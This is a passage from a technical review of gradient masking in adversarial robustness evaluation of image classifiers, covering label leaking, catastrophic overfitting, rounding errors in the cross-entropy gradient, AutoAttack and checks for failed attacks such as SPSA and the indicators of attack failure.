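When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the network was more accurate on attacked images (88.7% at $\epsilon = 8$) than on clean ones (76.6%). A working attack should never raise accuracy, since it could leave the image unchanged. They call this label leaking. They believe that FGSM, which uses the true label to compute its step, changes the image so simply and predictably that the network learns to infer the label from the change. The effect disappeared when they used attacks that ignore the true label or take many steps.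 They recommend against testing with FGSM in its usual form and suggest replacing the true label with the network's own prediction.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack didn't use true labels. For small perturbations, moving along the gradient direction slightly lowered the loss instead of raising it, so the attacked images were easier to classify. The same happens in the original two-input example, which has no hidden label. FGSM raises the margin from 0.5 to 0.6, which lowers the loss from 0.474 to 0.437. A misleading gradient can therefore cause the effect on its own, although networks may also learn to recognise FGSM's pattern.

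Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain why training leads to such gradients. Single-step training minimises the loss at the FGSM point $x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}$ and assumes that this is close to the worst loss in the allowed region. A flexible network can make the training loss small in two ways. It can become robust, or it can bend its loss surface so that FGSM picks a harmless point:

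$$L(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta, y)$$

In the two-input example, the loss is 0.437 at the FGSM point and 0.798 at the worst allowed point, so training on the FGSM point alone would do little to remove the adversarial examples.

They tested this account on Kurakin and colleagues' network. A single step there reached on average only 7% of the loss that an iterated attack found, compared with 19% on an ordinary network. The gradient was larger than on the ordinary network, with an average norm of 0.17 compared with 0.10, so this defect differs from saturation. The loss surface was sharply curved close to the image, so the gradient there was a poor guide to the wider region.

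If the misleading curvature is confined to the area around the image, a random step should escape it. Tramèr and colleagues designed R+FGSM to do this by starting with a random step. The table shows error rates on ImageNet at a limit of 16/256 for a targeted version that uses half the limit for the random step.

| Attack | Ordinary network | After single-step training |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
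| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

On the trained network, a random first step was more useful than a first step along the gradient. Adversarial examples from the trained network were also less effective on other models, giving an undefended network an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples from an ordinary network. Single-step training had both weakened the attack and made the network better at resisting it.

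Adding the random step to the training attack didn't solve the problem on MNIST, where the resulting network was over 90% accurate against the randomised attack but 18.0% accurate under 20-step PGD. Tramèr and colleagues then took some of the adversarial training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network in training can't influence. This reduced the masking, and two gradient steps were again more effective against the newly trained networks than a random step followed by one gradient step. These networks resisted adversarial examples from other models better but still failed against iterated white-box attacks.

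### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with PGD takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training, so researchers still try to make single-step training work. It often works for a while and then collapses, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that FGSM and PGD raise the loss by similar amounts early in training. Later, the loss surface becomes sharply curved near the images, and PGD raises the loss much more than FGSM.

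In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a network in plain FGSM training went from 45% to 0.5% accuracy under ten-step PGD within one epoch, but continued to withstand FGSM throughout. Across checkpoints saved every 100 batches, accuracy on clean images rose as accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%. Someone monitoring only the training loss and clean accuracy would have had no warning. The paper attributes the collapse to weight drift that the training loss doesn't reflect.

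*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. A single step explores few adversarial directions, and the network learns to respond to those. As evidence, the paper reports that predictions for attacked images of the same class were much more alike after FGSM training than after PGD training. Both accounts could be true, since a drift in the weights could be how the network acquires this response.

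Random starts are one remedy, and Teymourian and colleagues list others that use larger noise or adapt the step size during training. Single-step training can give real robustness when it avoids the collapse. In Yu and colleagues' table, a CIFAR-10 network trained with one such method keeps 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. The MNIST result of Tramèr and colleagues shows that a random start doesn't guarantee such robustness.

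Starting from a pre-trained model may also help prevent catastrophic overfitting. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), FGSM training from scratch on a dataset of 256 object categories produced a model with almost no robustness to PGD at $\epsilon = 8$. Fine-tuning small parts of a pre-trained transformer with FGSM stayed stable up to an $\epsilon$ of about 16 or 24, depending on which parts were trained. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still describes catastrophic overfitting as a central obstacle to fast adversarial training.

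### Three failures in ordinary networks

Lee and Chandrakasan looked for misleading attack failures in networks trained in the usual way and found three causes.

The first defect is a cross-entropy loss close to zero, as in defensive distillation. Large weights can inflate the margin without changing any label, and little prevents this when a network is trained without a penalty on large weights. One correction has been to attack towards the second most likely class, for which the loss is large.

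The second cause is that a perturbation changes which ReLU and max-pooling units are active, so the gradient at the original image is computed through different units from those that determine the prediction for the perturbed image. BPDA can correct for this by replacing both operations with smooth functions on the backward pass.

The table gives the accuracy of three undefended networks at 4/255. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

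| Network | Attack | Standard | Loss corrected | Units corrected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | FGSM | 28.66% | 9.93% | 26.92% | 6.89% |
| | PGD | 6.26% | 0.10% | 6.11% | 0.07% |
| SVHN, large | FGSM | 49.74% | 45.46% | 39.69% | 34.30% |
| | PGD | 4.06% | 3.73% | 3.79% | 3.69% |
| TinyImageNet, large | FGSM | 19.78% | 3.36% | 18.24% | 2.88% |
| | PGD | 2.02% | 0.40% | 1.58% | 0.36% |

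The near-zero loss affected both FGSM and PGD on the first and third networks. Unit switching mattered mostly for FGSM, because its single large step switches more units. On the SVHN network, correcting for unit switching lowered accuracy by ten points under FGSM and by less than half a point under PGD.

The third cause is too few steps. The CIFAR-10 network trained with excessive weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept 7.11% accuracy after five PGD steps but almost none after 100. A network trained without regularisation kept only 0.12% after five steps, so a tester who stopped at five might have concluded that weight decay had made the first network robust.

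Such failures can distort comparisons between ordinary networks. Making a CIFAR-10 network 16 times wider seemed to improve its accuracy under an $\ell_2$ PGD attack by 10.14 points. After Lee and Chandrakasan corrected the loss and the unit gradients, the improvement shrank to 0.41 points. An adversarially trained network's accuracy changed much less, falling from 65.58% to 64.82% under PGD and from 67.62% to 66.46% under FGSM.

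### Rounding errors in the cross-entropy gradient

A gradient can lose accuracy before it becomes exactly zero. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart, so with two classes $p_y$ rounds to 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. The coefficient $p_y - 1$ is then zero, although the rival class's probability can still be positive. The gradient therefore keeps the term for raising the rival's logit but loses the term for lowering the correct one.

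Yu and colleagues analyse how to rescale the logits to reduce such errors. While the label is still correct, multiplying all logits by $c$ gives a cross-entropy gradient whose most important part is

$$c\,(1-p_1)\,\nabla_x(z_{(2)} - z_{(1)})$$

where $p_1$ is the top class's probability after rescaling and $z_{(2)}$ is the second-largest logit. They treat the rounding error as having a fixed upper bound, so its relative effect is smallest when $c(1-p_1)$ is largest. A very small $c$ shrinks this product directly, and a very large one saturates softmax.

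With two classes and a margin of $\Delta$, the product is $c/(1+e^{c\Delta})$, which is largest when $c\Delta$ is about 1.28. For the enlarged two-input example, where the margin is 500, the best $c$ is about 0.0026. The gradient at the start then becomes about $(0.56, 0.056)$ instead of zero, so PGD can proceed.

Their method recomputes the best $c$ at every step. An earlier version rescaled the gap between the two largest logits to 1. In the two-class case, this makes the product only about 3% smaller than its maximum, which may be why the two versions differed by at most 0.2 points on the 15 CIFAR-10 networks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit. Accuracy under the new version was 39 points lower than under ordinary cross-entropy on the level-set network, and 0.6 to 3.2 points lower on the other 14.

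Yu and colleagues take this consistent gain as evidence that rounding is a general weakness of cross-entropy attacks. The evidence is strong for the level-set network, but the smaller gains could have another cause, because rescaling also changes how much weight the gradient gives to each wrong class. Adversarially trained networks are usually not confident enough to cause severe rounding errors, so much of the improvement may come from a better gradient direction. Running the same attacks in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two effects.

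### Ballot-reading networks

*Busting the Paper Ballot* describes severe rounding failures in undefended networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. Most of these networks classify clear examples with over 99.9% accuracy.

On the first step of PGD, a ResNet-20 trained on clear marks had a zero gradient for all 1,000 test images. A smaller convolutional network had a zero gradient for all 500 filled bubbles but for none of the 500 empty ones, and a linear classifier never had a zero gradient.

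For one image, the ResNet's two logits were 49.218 and −48.582. The second class's probability should have been about $3\times10^{-43}$, but the computation returned zero. That value is below the range that 32-bit numbers represent at full precision. The probabilities were then exactly 1 and 0, and the gradient vanished. A similar image with logits of 18.516 and −18.059 gave a probability of $1.3\times10^{-16}$ and a usable gradient.

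The researchers ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and with the numerator of the DLR loss, which is the C&W loss. They dropped DLR's denominator because it requires a third logit. The table gives accuracy at three limits. Some networks were also trained on faint or partial marks. CaiT is a transformer.

| Network | Training marks | Loss | 8/255 | 32/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Clear | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
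| | | C&W | 100% | 92.1% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | Clear and faint | Cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| | | C&W | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Clear and faint | Cross-entropy | 100% | 2.0% | 45.3% |
| | | C&W | 100% | 2.3% | 0% |
| CaiT | Clear and faint | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.9% | 0% |
| | | C&W | 100% | 49.9% | 0% |

A limit of 255/255 lets the attacker replace a filled bubble with an empty one, so the 100% in the first row can't be real robustness. On the same images, CaiT gave the same results with both losses, so cross-entropy isn't always the cause.

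Random starts don't reliably fix the problem, because the gradient is often still zero at the new starting point. Lee and Chandrakasan had reported masking in undefended networks five years before the researchers, who believed they were the first to observe it. Robustness tests of an undefended network can therefore also need a second loss, particularly when the network is the baseline for judging a defence.

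## Checking a result without trusting the gradient

A better loss or more steps can fix an attack if the logit gradients are reliable. If they might not be, a tester needs checks that don't depend on the gradient.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. Each contradicts something that should hold for a well-run attack.

If a one-step attack beats an iterative one, the iterative attack has probably become stuck, since it could have taken the same step and then continued. A badly chosen step size can also produce this result, as in Rajhans and Khawarev's tests, so it is evidence of a faulty attack but not necessarily of a faulty model.

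*A black-box attack beats a white-box one.* A white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows and could run the same attack.

*An attack with no limit falls short of 100% success.* Without a limit, the attacker can turn any image into a picture of something else. Even an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.5 is enough to defeat a classifier, because the attacker can then make every pixel mid-grey, which makes all test images identical. The classifier gives them all the same label, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%.

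Random sampling can find adversarial examples where gradient attacks fail. To check for this, Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation limit. An attack that follows a useful gradient should do better than random sampling.

*A larger perturbation limit doesn't increase success.* A larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does. The test needs an iterative attack, since FGSM can step over adversarial examples at larger limits.

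The ImageNet compression defences that Räber and colleagues tested show two of these signs. When they replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random noise, the attack worked almost as well. CRDR appears here in its most realistic setting, and they don't attribute its robustness to masking.

| Attack | Accuracy with Hyperprior | Accuracy with CRDR |
|---|---|---|
| PGD through the defence, 8/255, 10 steps | 78.72% | 23.92% |
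| PGD on the classifier alone, 8/255 | 27.16% | 57.36% |
| PGD through the defence, 2/255, 400 steps | 79.06% | 36.92% |
| PGD through the defence, 16/255, 400 steps | 77.84% | 1.30% |

With Hyperprior, an attacker who ignored the defence did far better than one who differentiated through it, and making the limit eight times larger barely helped. Neither happened with CRDR.

In the two-input example with a rounding layer, FGSM and PGD both stay at $(0,0)$, so comparing them doesn't reveal the fault. The other tests all do. PGD still fails when the perturbation limit is raised or removed, but random sampling succeeds easily because 100 uniform draws have only a 0.04% chance of all missing the misclassified 7.5% of the square.

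### Why random sampling weakens in high dimensions

Random sampling works in that example because there are only two inputs. Suppose instead that the margin is linear in $n$ inputs, with a slope of size $w$ in each. The sign step lowers it by $\epsilon n w$. In a uniformly random change, most of the effects cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of only $\epsilon w\sqrt{n/3}$. The sign step is therefore $\sqrt{3n}$ standard deviations from the average random change, or 96 for a CIFAR-10 image.

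Suppose that this model is so fragile that a sign step of a tenth of the limit changes the label. A random change would have to be 9.6 standard deviations from the average to do the same. The chance of that is less than one in $10^{20}$, so 100,000 draws would almost certainly find nothing. Random sampling is strong evidence of gradient masking when it succeeds where PGD fails, but the tester learns almost nothing from its failure on images of ordinary size.

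### Attacks that use no gradient from the target

SPSA, which Uesato and colleagues brought into robustness testing in 2018, searches more efficiently than random sampling and still avoids the model's gradient. It estimates a slope from the outputs at two points on either side of the input. In the rounded example, with a distance of $c = 0.1$ along the direction $(1,1)$, the margin is 0.39 on one side and 0.61 on the other, which gives the estimate $-1.1\,(1,1)$. The direction $(1,-1)$ gives $-0.9\,(1,-1)$. The average of the two estimates is $(-1, -0.1)$, which is exactly the gradient of the model without rounding.

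If $c$ is only 0.001, all four points round to $(0,0)$ and the estimate is zero. SPSA can overcome small-scale defects only if $c$ is larger than they are.

SPSA is also noisy when the input has many dimensions, because each estimate mixes the effects of all of them. If all $n$ derivatives have the same size, an average over $k$ random directions has the right sign for each one with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{k/n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a CIFAR-10 image and 128 directions, this is about 58%. A step using these estimated signs takes 256 queries and, on a linear loss, achieves about 16% of the gain of a step using the true signs. The attack may therefore achieve much less than it would with a sound gradient.

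SPSA can't fix a bad loss either. When the logits in the example are 1,000 times larger, the cross-entropy is practically zero at every nearby point, so the two loss values don't differ and the estimate is zero.

Square Attack searches at random instead of estimating a slope. It repeatedly picks a random square patch of the image, shifts each colour in the patch up or down by the full limit, and keeps the new image only if the loss improves. The patches get smaller during the run. Flat or misleading derivatives don't affect this search, but random model outputs do, because a change can look like an improvement by chance.

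Croce and Hein tried to compensate for the randomness by averaging 20 outputs before accepting each change. On one randomised CIFAR-10 ensemble with 82.39% clean accuracy, Square Attack still reduced accuracy only to 78.61%, while Auto-PGD with averaged gradients reduced it to 48.81%. Croce and Hein had also cut Square Attack from 5,000 steps to 1,000 to save time, which may explain part of the gap.

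Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. A typical one starts from an image that the model already mislabels and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Saturated probabilities don't affect such an attack, but each query yields very little information, so it needs many. Its results also lie close to the decision boundary, where a randomised model's prediction may change from one run to the next. Croce and Hein left FAB out of their randomised tests because it too returns points on or near the boundary.

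Transfer attacks use a substitute model's gradient instead of the target's, so they miss weaknesses the two models don't share. Pintor and colleagues re-examined a JPEG-compression defence whose designers had attacked the undefended network with DeepFool and transferred the resulting examples to the defended one. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so its examples are fragile, and the defended network's accuracy stayed at 74%. An attack that approximated the compression step on the backward pass and aimed for confident mistakes reduced that accuracy to 1%.

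Gradients are a weaker guide over text, because words are discrete and an attacker can't take a small step from one to the next.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks that tend to fail for different reasons, and an image counts as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein fixed all the settings in advance so that testers wouldn't have to tune them. The table describes each attack and its results on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. "Improved" counts the models on which that attack alone gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The shortfall is the largest gap between the attack and the best of the four on any model.

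| Component | What it does | Improved | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Raises the loss within the limit; 100 steps, no restarts | 21 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | The same with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits; 100 steps for each of 9 target classes | 45 | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest successful change; 100 steps for each of 9 targets | 39 | 59 points |
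| Square Attack | Random search without gradients; 5,000 queries | 17 | 70 points |

On 48 of the 49 models, the four attacks together gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported, and on 13 the difference was more than ten points. Croce and Hein chose targeted versions of DLR and FAB because these were usually stronger. On datasets other than MNIST, targeting improved Auto-PGD with DLR on 35 of 36 models, in one case lowering accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%. They kept cross-entropy untargeted partly because that version worked best on randomised defences.

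Three of the models show why a mixture helps. Two are Mądry and colleagues' networks. The other, a k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) network for CIFAR-10, keeps only the most active units in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its output jumps whenever a small change to the input alters which units are kept.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | k-WTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 90.57% | 44.75% | 39.99% |
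| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 90.57% | 44.28% | 32.34% |
| FAB, targeted | 93.69% | 44.75% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 88.56% | 53.10% | 20.44% |
| All four | 88.50% | 44.04% | 18.50% |
| Original paper | 89.62% | 47.04% | 52.4% |

On k-WTA, FAB didn't fool the network on any additional images, and Square Attack beat the best gradient attack by almost 12 points. But on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack was the weakest of the four by more than eight points.

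Square Attack lowered the reported accuracy on all nine MNIST models, and on eight of them it was stronger than every gradient attack. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign. But one of those eight models has been proven robust on at least 93.32% of its test images. Its accuracy was 93.97% under Square Attack and 94.88% under the best gradient attack, so the gradient attacks had missed some adversarial examples, but nearly all the measured robustness was real. RobustBench now flags a model when Square Attack does better than the gradient attacks. Such a flag needn't mean that the defence has failed, and the size of the gap matters more than its existence.

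Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It has since become the standard test, and Gonçalves and colleagues describe it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. Pintor and colleagues mainly criticise AutoAttack and similar collections for running attacks without checking whether a known failure has occurred. But AutoAttack does now print warnings about randomness and zero gradients. When it finds no adversarial example, it returns the original image, which can distort a test that transfers its outputs to another model.

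Its most reliable component is also unreliable on some defences. Pintor and colleagues found a defence that kept 68% accuracy against Auto-PGD with the DLR loss but 3% with cross-entropy. That 65-point gap is far outside the range Croce and Hein had observed, so a bound measured on one collection of models may not hold for a new kind of defence.

### A defence that passes the five tests

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs of masking might not cover every case. Many later papers still treated a defence that showed none of these signs as free of masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that use the list this way and gives a counterexample.

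Their example is parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or activations each time it runs:

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha_i\,\eta$$

Here $v_i$ is a weight or activation, $\eta$ is Gaussian noise on the scale of that layer's values, and training learns the coefficient $\alpha_i$. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained ImageNet networks with and without the noise, then attacked them using ten-step PGD with five restarts. They repeated the attack with expectation over transformation (EOT), averaging 25 gradients per step for ResNet-50 and 5 for DeiT-S, a transformer. The table covers one version of the noise, applied to the weights.

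| Network and limit | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

In all 16 tested combinations of network, limit and type of noise, the noisy network looked more robust than the plain one under ordinary PGD, but less robust once the attack averaged its gradients.

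The evidence is incomplete because Popovic and colleagues relied on the defence's original paper for the claim that it passes the five tests, and didn't repeat them all on their own networks. Their results do confirm that PGD beat FGSM on every noisy network. Such a defence could pass because the noise makes each gradient less accurate but not useless, so PGD still improves with more steps and larger limits, but more slowly than it should. The five tests are good at detecting an attack that has stopped working, but here the attack still worked and overstated accuracy by 16 points on ResNet-50 at 4/255.

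Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the list, while conceding that even this may not catch every case.

### Measuring whether a step does what the gradient predicts

One response has been to measure the gradient's usefulness directly. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Slope*, compare the increase in loss that the gradient predicts for one step with the increase that actually follows. For an $\ell_\infty$ step of size $\eta$, the measure is

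$$S(x) = \frac{\eta\,\|g\|_1}{L(x+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)) - L(x)}$$

A value near 1 means the prediction was accurate. A value between 0 and 1 means the loss rose more than predicted, and a negative value means it fell.

In the two-input example without rounding, a step of 0.25 has a predicted gain of 0.104 and an actual gain of 0.113, so $S$ is 0.92. A step of 1 has a predicted gain of 0.415, but the loss falls by 0.037, so $S$ is −11.3. Because $S$ depends on the step size, it should be computed at the step size the attack uses.

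On example images, $S$ was −0.002 for a k-WTA network and 0 for a distilled network attacked through cross-entropy. It was 1.003 for the same distilled network attacked through its logits, 0.260 for an ordinary network and 1.188 for an adversarially trained one. $S$ separated masked from informative gradients in all five cases, which is encouraging, but the test is small. $S$ also covers only one step, so a noisy gradient that helps a little on average could score well and still give a weak attack.

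A related check compares the gradient with a finite difference. For a chosen direction $v$, the tester asks whether

$$v\cdot g \approx \frac{L(x+\eta v)-L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}$$

A large mismatch means that there is a software error or that the gradient holds only very close to the input. Agreement at a tiny $\eta$ shows only that backpropagation returned the correct derivative, which can still be useless. In the rounded example, both sides equal zero when $\eta$ is 0.001, so the check passes. When $\eta$ is 0.1, the right-hand side is no longer zero, so the check correctly fails.

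### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues automate a wider set of checks, which look for faults while an attack runs:

| Indicator | When it gives a warning |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, over 100 random points very close to the input |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different point |
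| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss |
| Transfer failure | An example fools the substitute model but not the real defence |
| Failure without a limit | The attack fails even with no limit on the change |

Each warning suggests a repair, such as BPDA for an unavailable gradient or EOT for an unstable loss. Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences, using 100 images for each, and compared the repaired attacks with Auto-PGD. To repair the attacks on the input transformations and k-WTA, they averaged over random points around the image.

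| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-WTA | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of weak examples | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

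An automatic attack came within two points of the repaired attack on four of the seven defences, but only one of the two losses worked on three of those four. Deep neural rejection, which adds an extra class for suspicious inputs, scores all classes nearly equally on unfamiliar images. This makes the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small, and the loss saturates.

No indicator gave a warning for an undefended network or for an adversarially trained one that kept 48% accuracy. That is the desired result for sound tests. Two indicators still gave warnings for k-WTA after the repairs, so its true accuracy may be lower than 9%.

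The indicators can also give a warning when little is wrong. On six other robust classifiers, Auto-PGD with no limit on perturbation size failed on two to ten of the ten images tested, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. For one of these defences, Auto-PGD on 100 images at 8/255 had left 59% accuracy with cross-entropy and 55% with DLR. Croce and Hein's full AutoAttack left 59.53% on the whole test set for a model from the same defence. An optimiser may fail far from the original image and still work well within a small limit, so the warning is a reason to try other attacks but doesn't measure how far off the result is.

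Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can find known bugs but can't show that a program has none.

### Adaptive attacks

None of these checks replaces an attack designed for the specific defence. Carlini and colleagues published detailed guidance on such testing in 2019, but Tramèr and colleagues later used adaptive attacks to break thirteen defences that had all appeared after it. Croce and Hein also found that papers which tried to follow the guidance could still overestimate robustness. They blame the lack of a procedure that works without retuning for each defence, and they intended AutoAttack to provide one.

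Against k-WTA, Auto-PGD with its standard settings left 28% to 40% accuracy in the two studies, and Square Attack left about 20%. Pintor and colleagues reasoned that the gradients were misleading because the network's output jumps as different units win. They adapted their attack to smooth out those jumps by averaging over 2,000 points around the image, and it left 9%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different numbers of images, but the adapted attack, which used gradients, did better than Square Attack, which did not.

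It is hard to tell when an attack has been adapted enough, and Pintor and colleagues note that this has mostly been a matter of judgement. Their transfer-failure indicator detects one clear mistake, attacking a substitute that leaves out part of the defence. It can't rule out a stronger attack by someone who understands the defence better.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that SPSA revealed gradient masking that white-box attacks had missed. Kernel machines classify an input by its similarity to training examples, and random feature classifiers approximate them with many random waves. SPSA lowered accuracy substantially more than the white-box attacks did with the Laplacian kernel, but it was always the weaker attack with the Gaussian kernel.

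Yadav and colleagues attribute the difference to the Laplacian kernel's waves, which sometimes have extremely high frequencies. The derivative of a single wave $\cos(\omega x)$ can be as large as $\omega$, so a wave with frequency 1,000 can contribute 1,000 times as much to the gradient as one with frequency 1, even though both vary the output over the same range. SPSA compares the outputs at points a distance $c$ on either side of $x$, and its estimate for one wave can't exceed $1/c$. With $c = 0.01$, the fast wave's contribution is at most 100, while the slow wave's is almost unchanged.

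Their conclusion that the Gaussian versions have no masking is less secure. SPSA is often weaker than a working gradient attack, so finding that it does no better than the white-box attacks is only mild evidence against masking. All their attacks also used cross-entropy, since the runs labelled AutoAttack included only its cross-entropy component. If the loss were saturated, SPSA and the white-box attacks would fail together. This matters for their most striking results, in which Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy at a limit of 40/255 on a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. Repeating the attacks with a second loss would be a simple further check.

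Räber and colleagues rely partly on the warning signs to argue that CRDR's robustness is real. Accuracy fell as the limit grew, and an attack using the true gradient was stronger than one on the classifier alone. Both results held with ten steps, but a ten-step attack at 8/255 leaves almost four times as much accuracy as a 400-step one, so a weak test can pass both checks. The loss around attacked images also varied about six times as much with CRDR as without it, and Räber and colleagues accept that this may reflect some masking.

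In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) defend ImageNet classifiers with a set of small filters. They train the filters so that the gradients through them point in different directions, which is meant to stop an attacker from finding one change that works for all of them. To rule out gradient masking, they report a finite-difference check on a vision transformer. The gradients had a median length of 1.67, and the median mismatch along random directions was between 0.005 and 0.008. They take these results as evidence that the gradients are informative.

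Those mismatches are small in absolute terms, but they are about as large as the slopes being checked. The transformer's input has about 150,000 values, so a gradient of length 1.67 typically implies a slope of only about $1.67/\sqrt{150{,}000}$, or 0.004, along a random unit direction. The check would therefore give similar numbers for a gradient unrelated to the true slope. Testing along the gradient's own direction, where the predicted slope is 1.67, would be far more informative.

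Another of their results comes close to a warning sign. On a ResNet at 4/255, PGD with averaged gradients through the filters left 53.78% accuracy. A momentum-based attack that ignored the filters and targeted only the classifier left 53.44%. AutoAttack with averaged gradients left somewhat less, 50.12%. Knowing the defence should normally help an attacker more than this, so stronger adaptive attacks may well lower the figure.

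Gonçalves and colleagues test their defence with a set of attacks now common for less unusual defences: FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, PGD on the C&W loss, and AutoAttack. The defence rescales a network's internal activations using a learned mask. Citing the failure of k-WTA, they made the mask differentiable to reduce the risk of obfuscated gradients. The table compares this defence with a version that uses an all-or-nothing mask, on the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 architecture at 8/255.

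| Network | PGD, 100 steps | C&W loss, 30 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 47.51% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| Hard mask | 50.10% | 51.28% | 46.83% |
| Differentiable mask | 57.01% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

The defence with the differentiable mask gained 9.5 points over the undefended network under PGD, but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Its lead over the hard mask shrank from 6.9 points to 0.5. The C&W loss removed much of the apparent gain with fewer than a third as many steps as PGD, which suggests that maximising cross-entropy was a poor way to find this network's adversarial examples. The defence still ranked first under AutoAttack among those compared in this setting.
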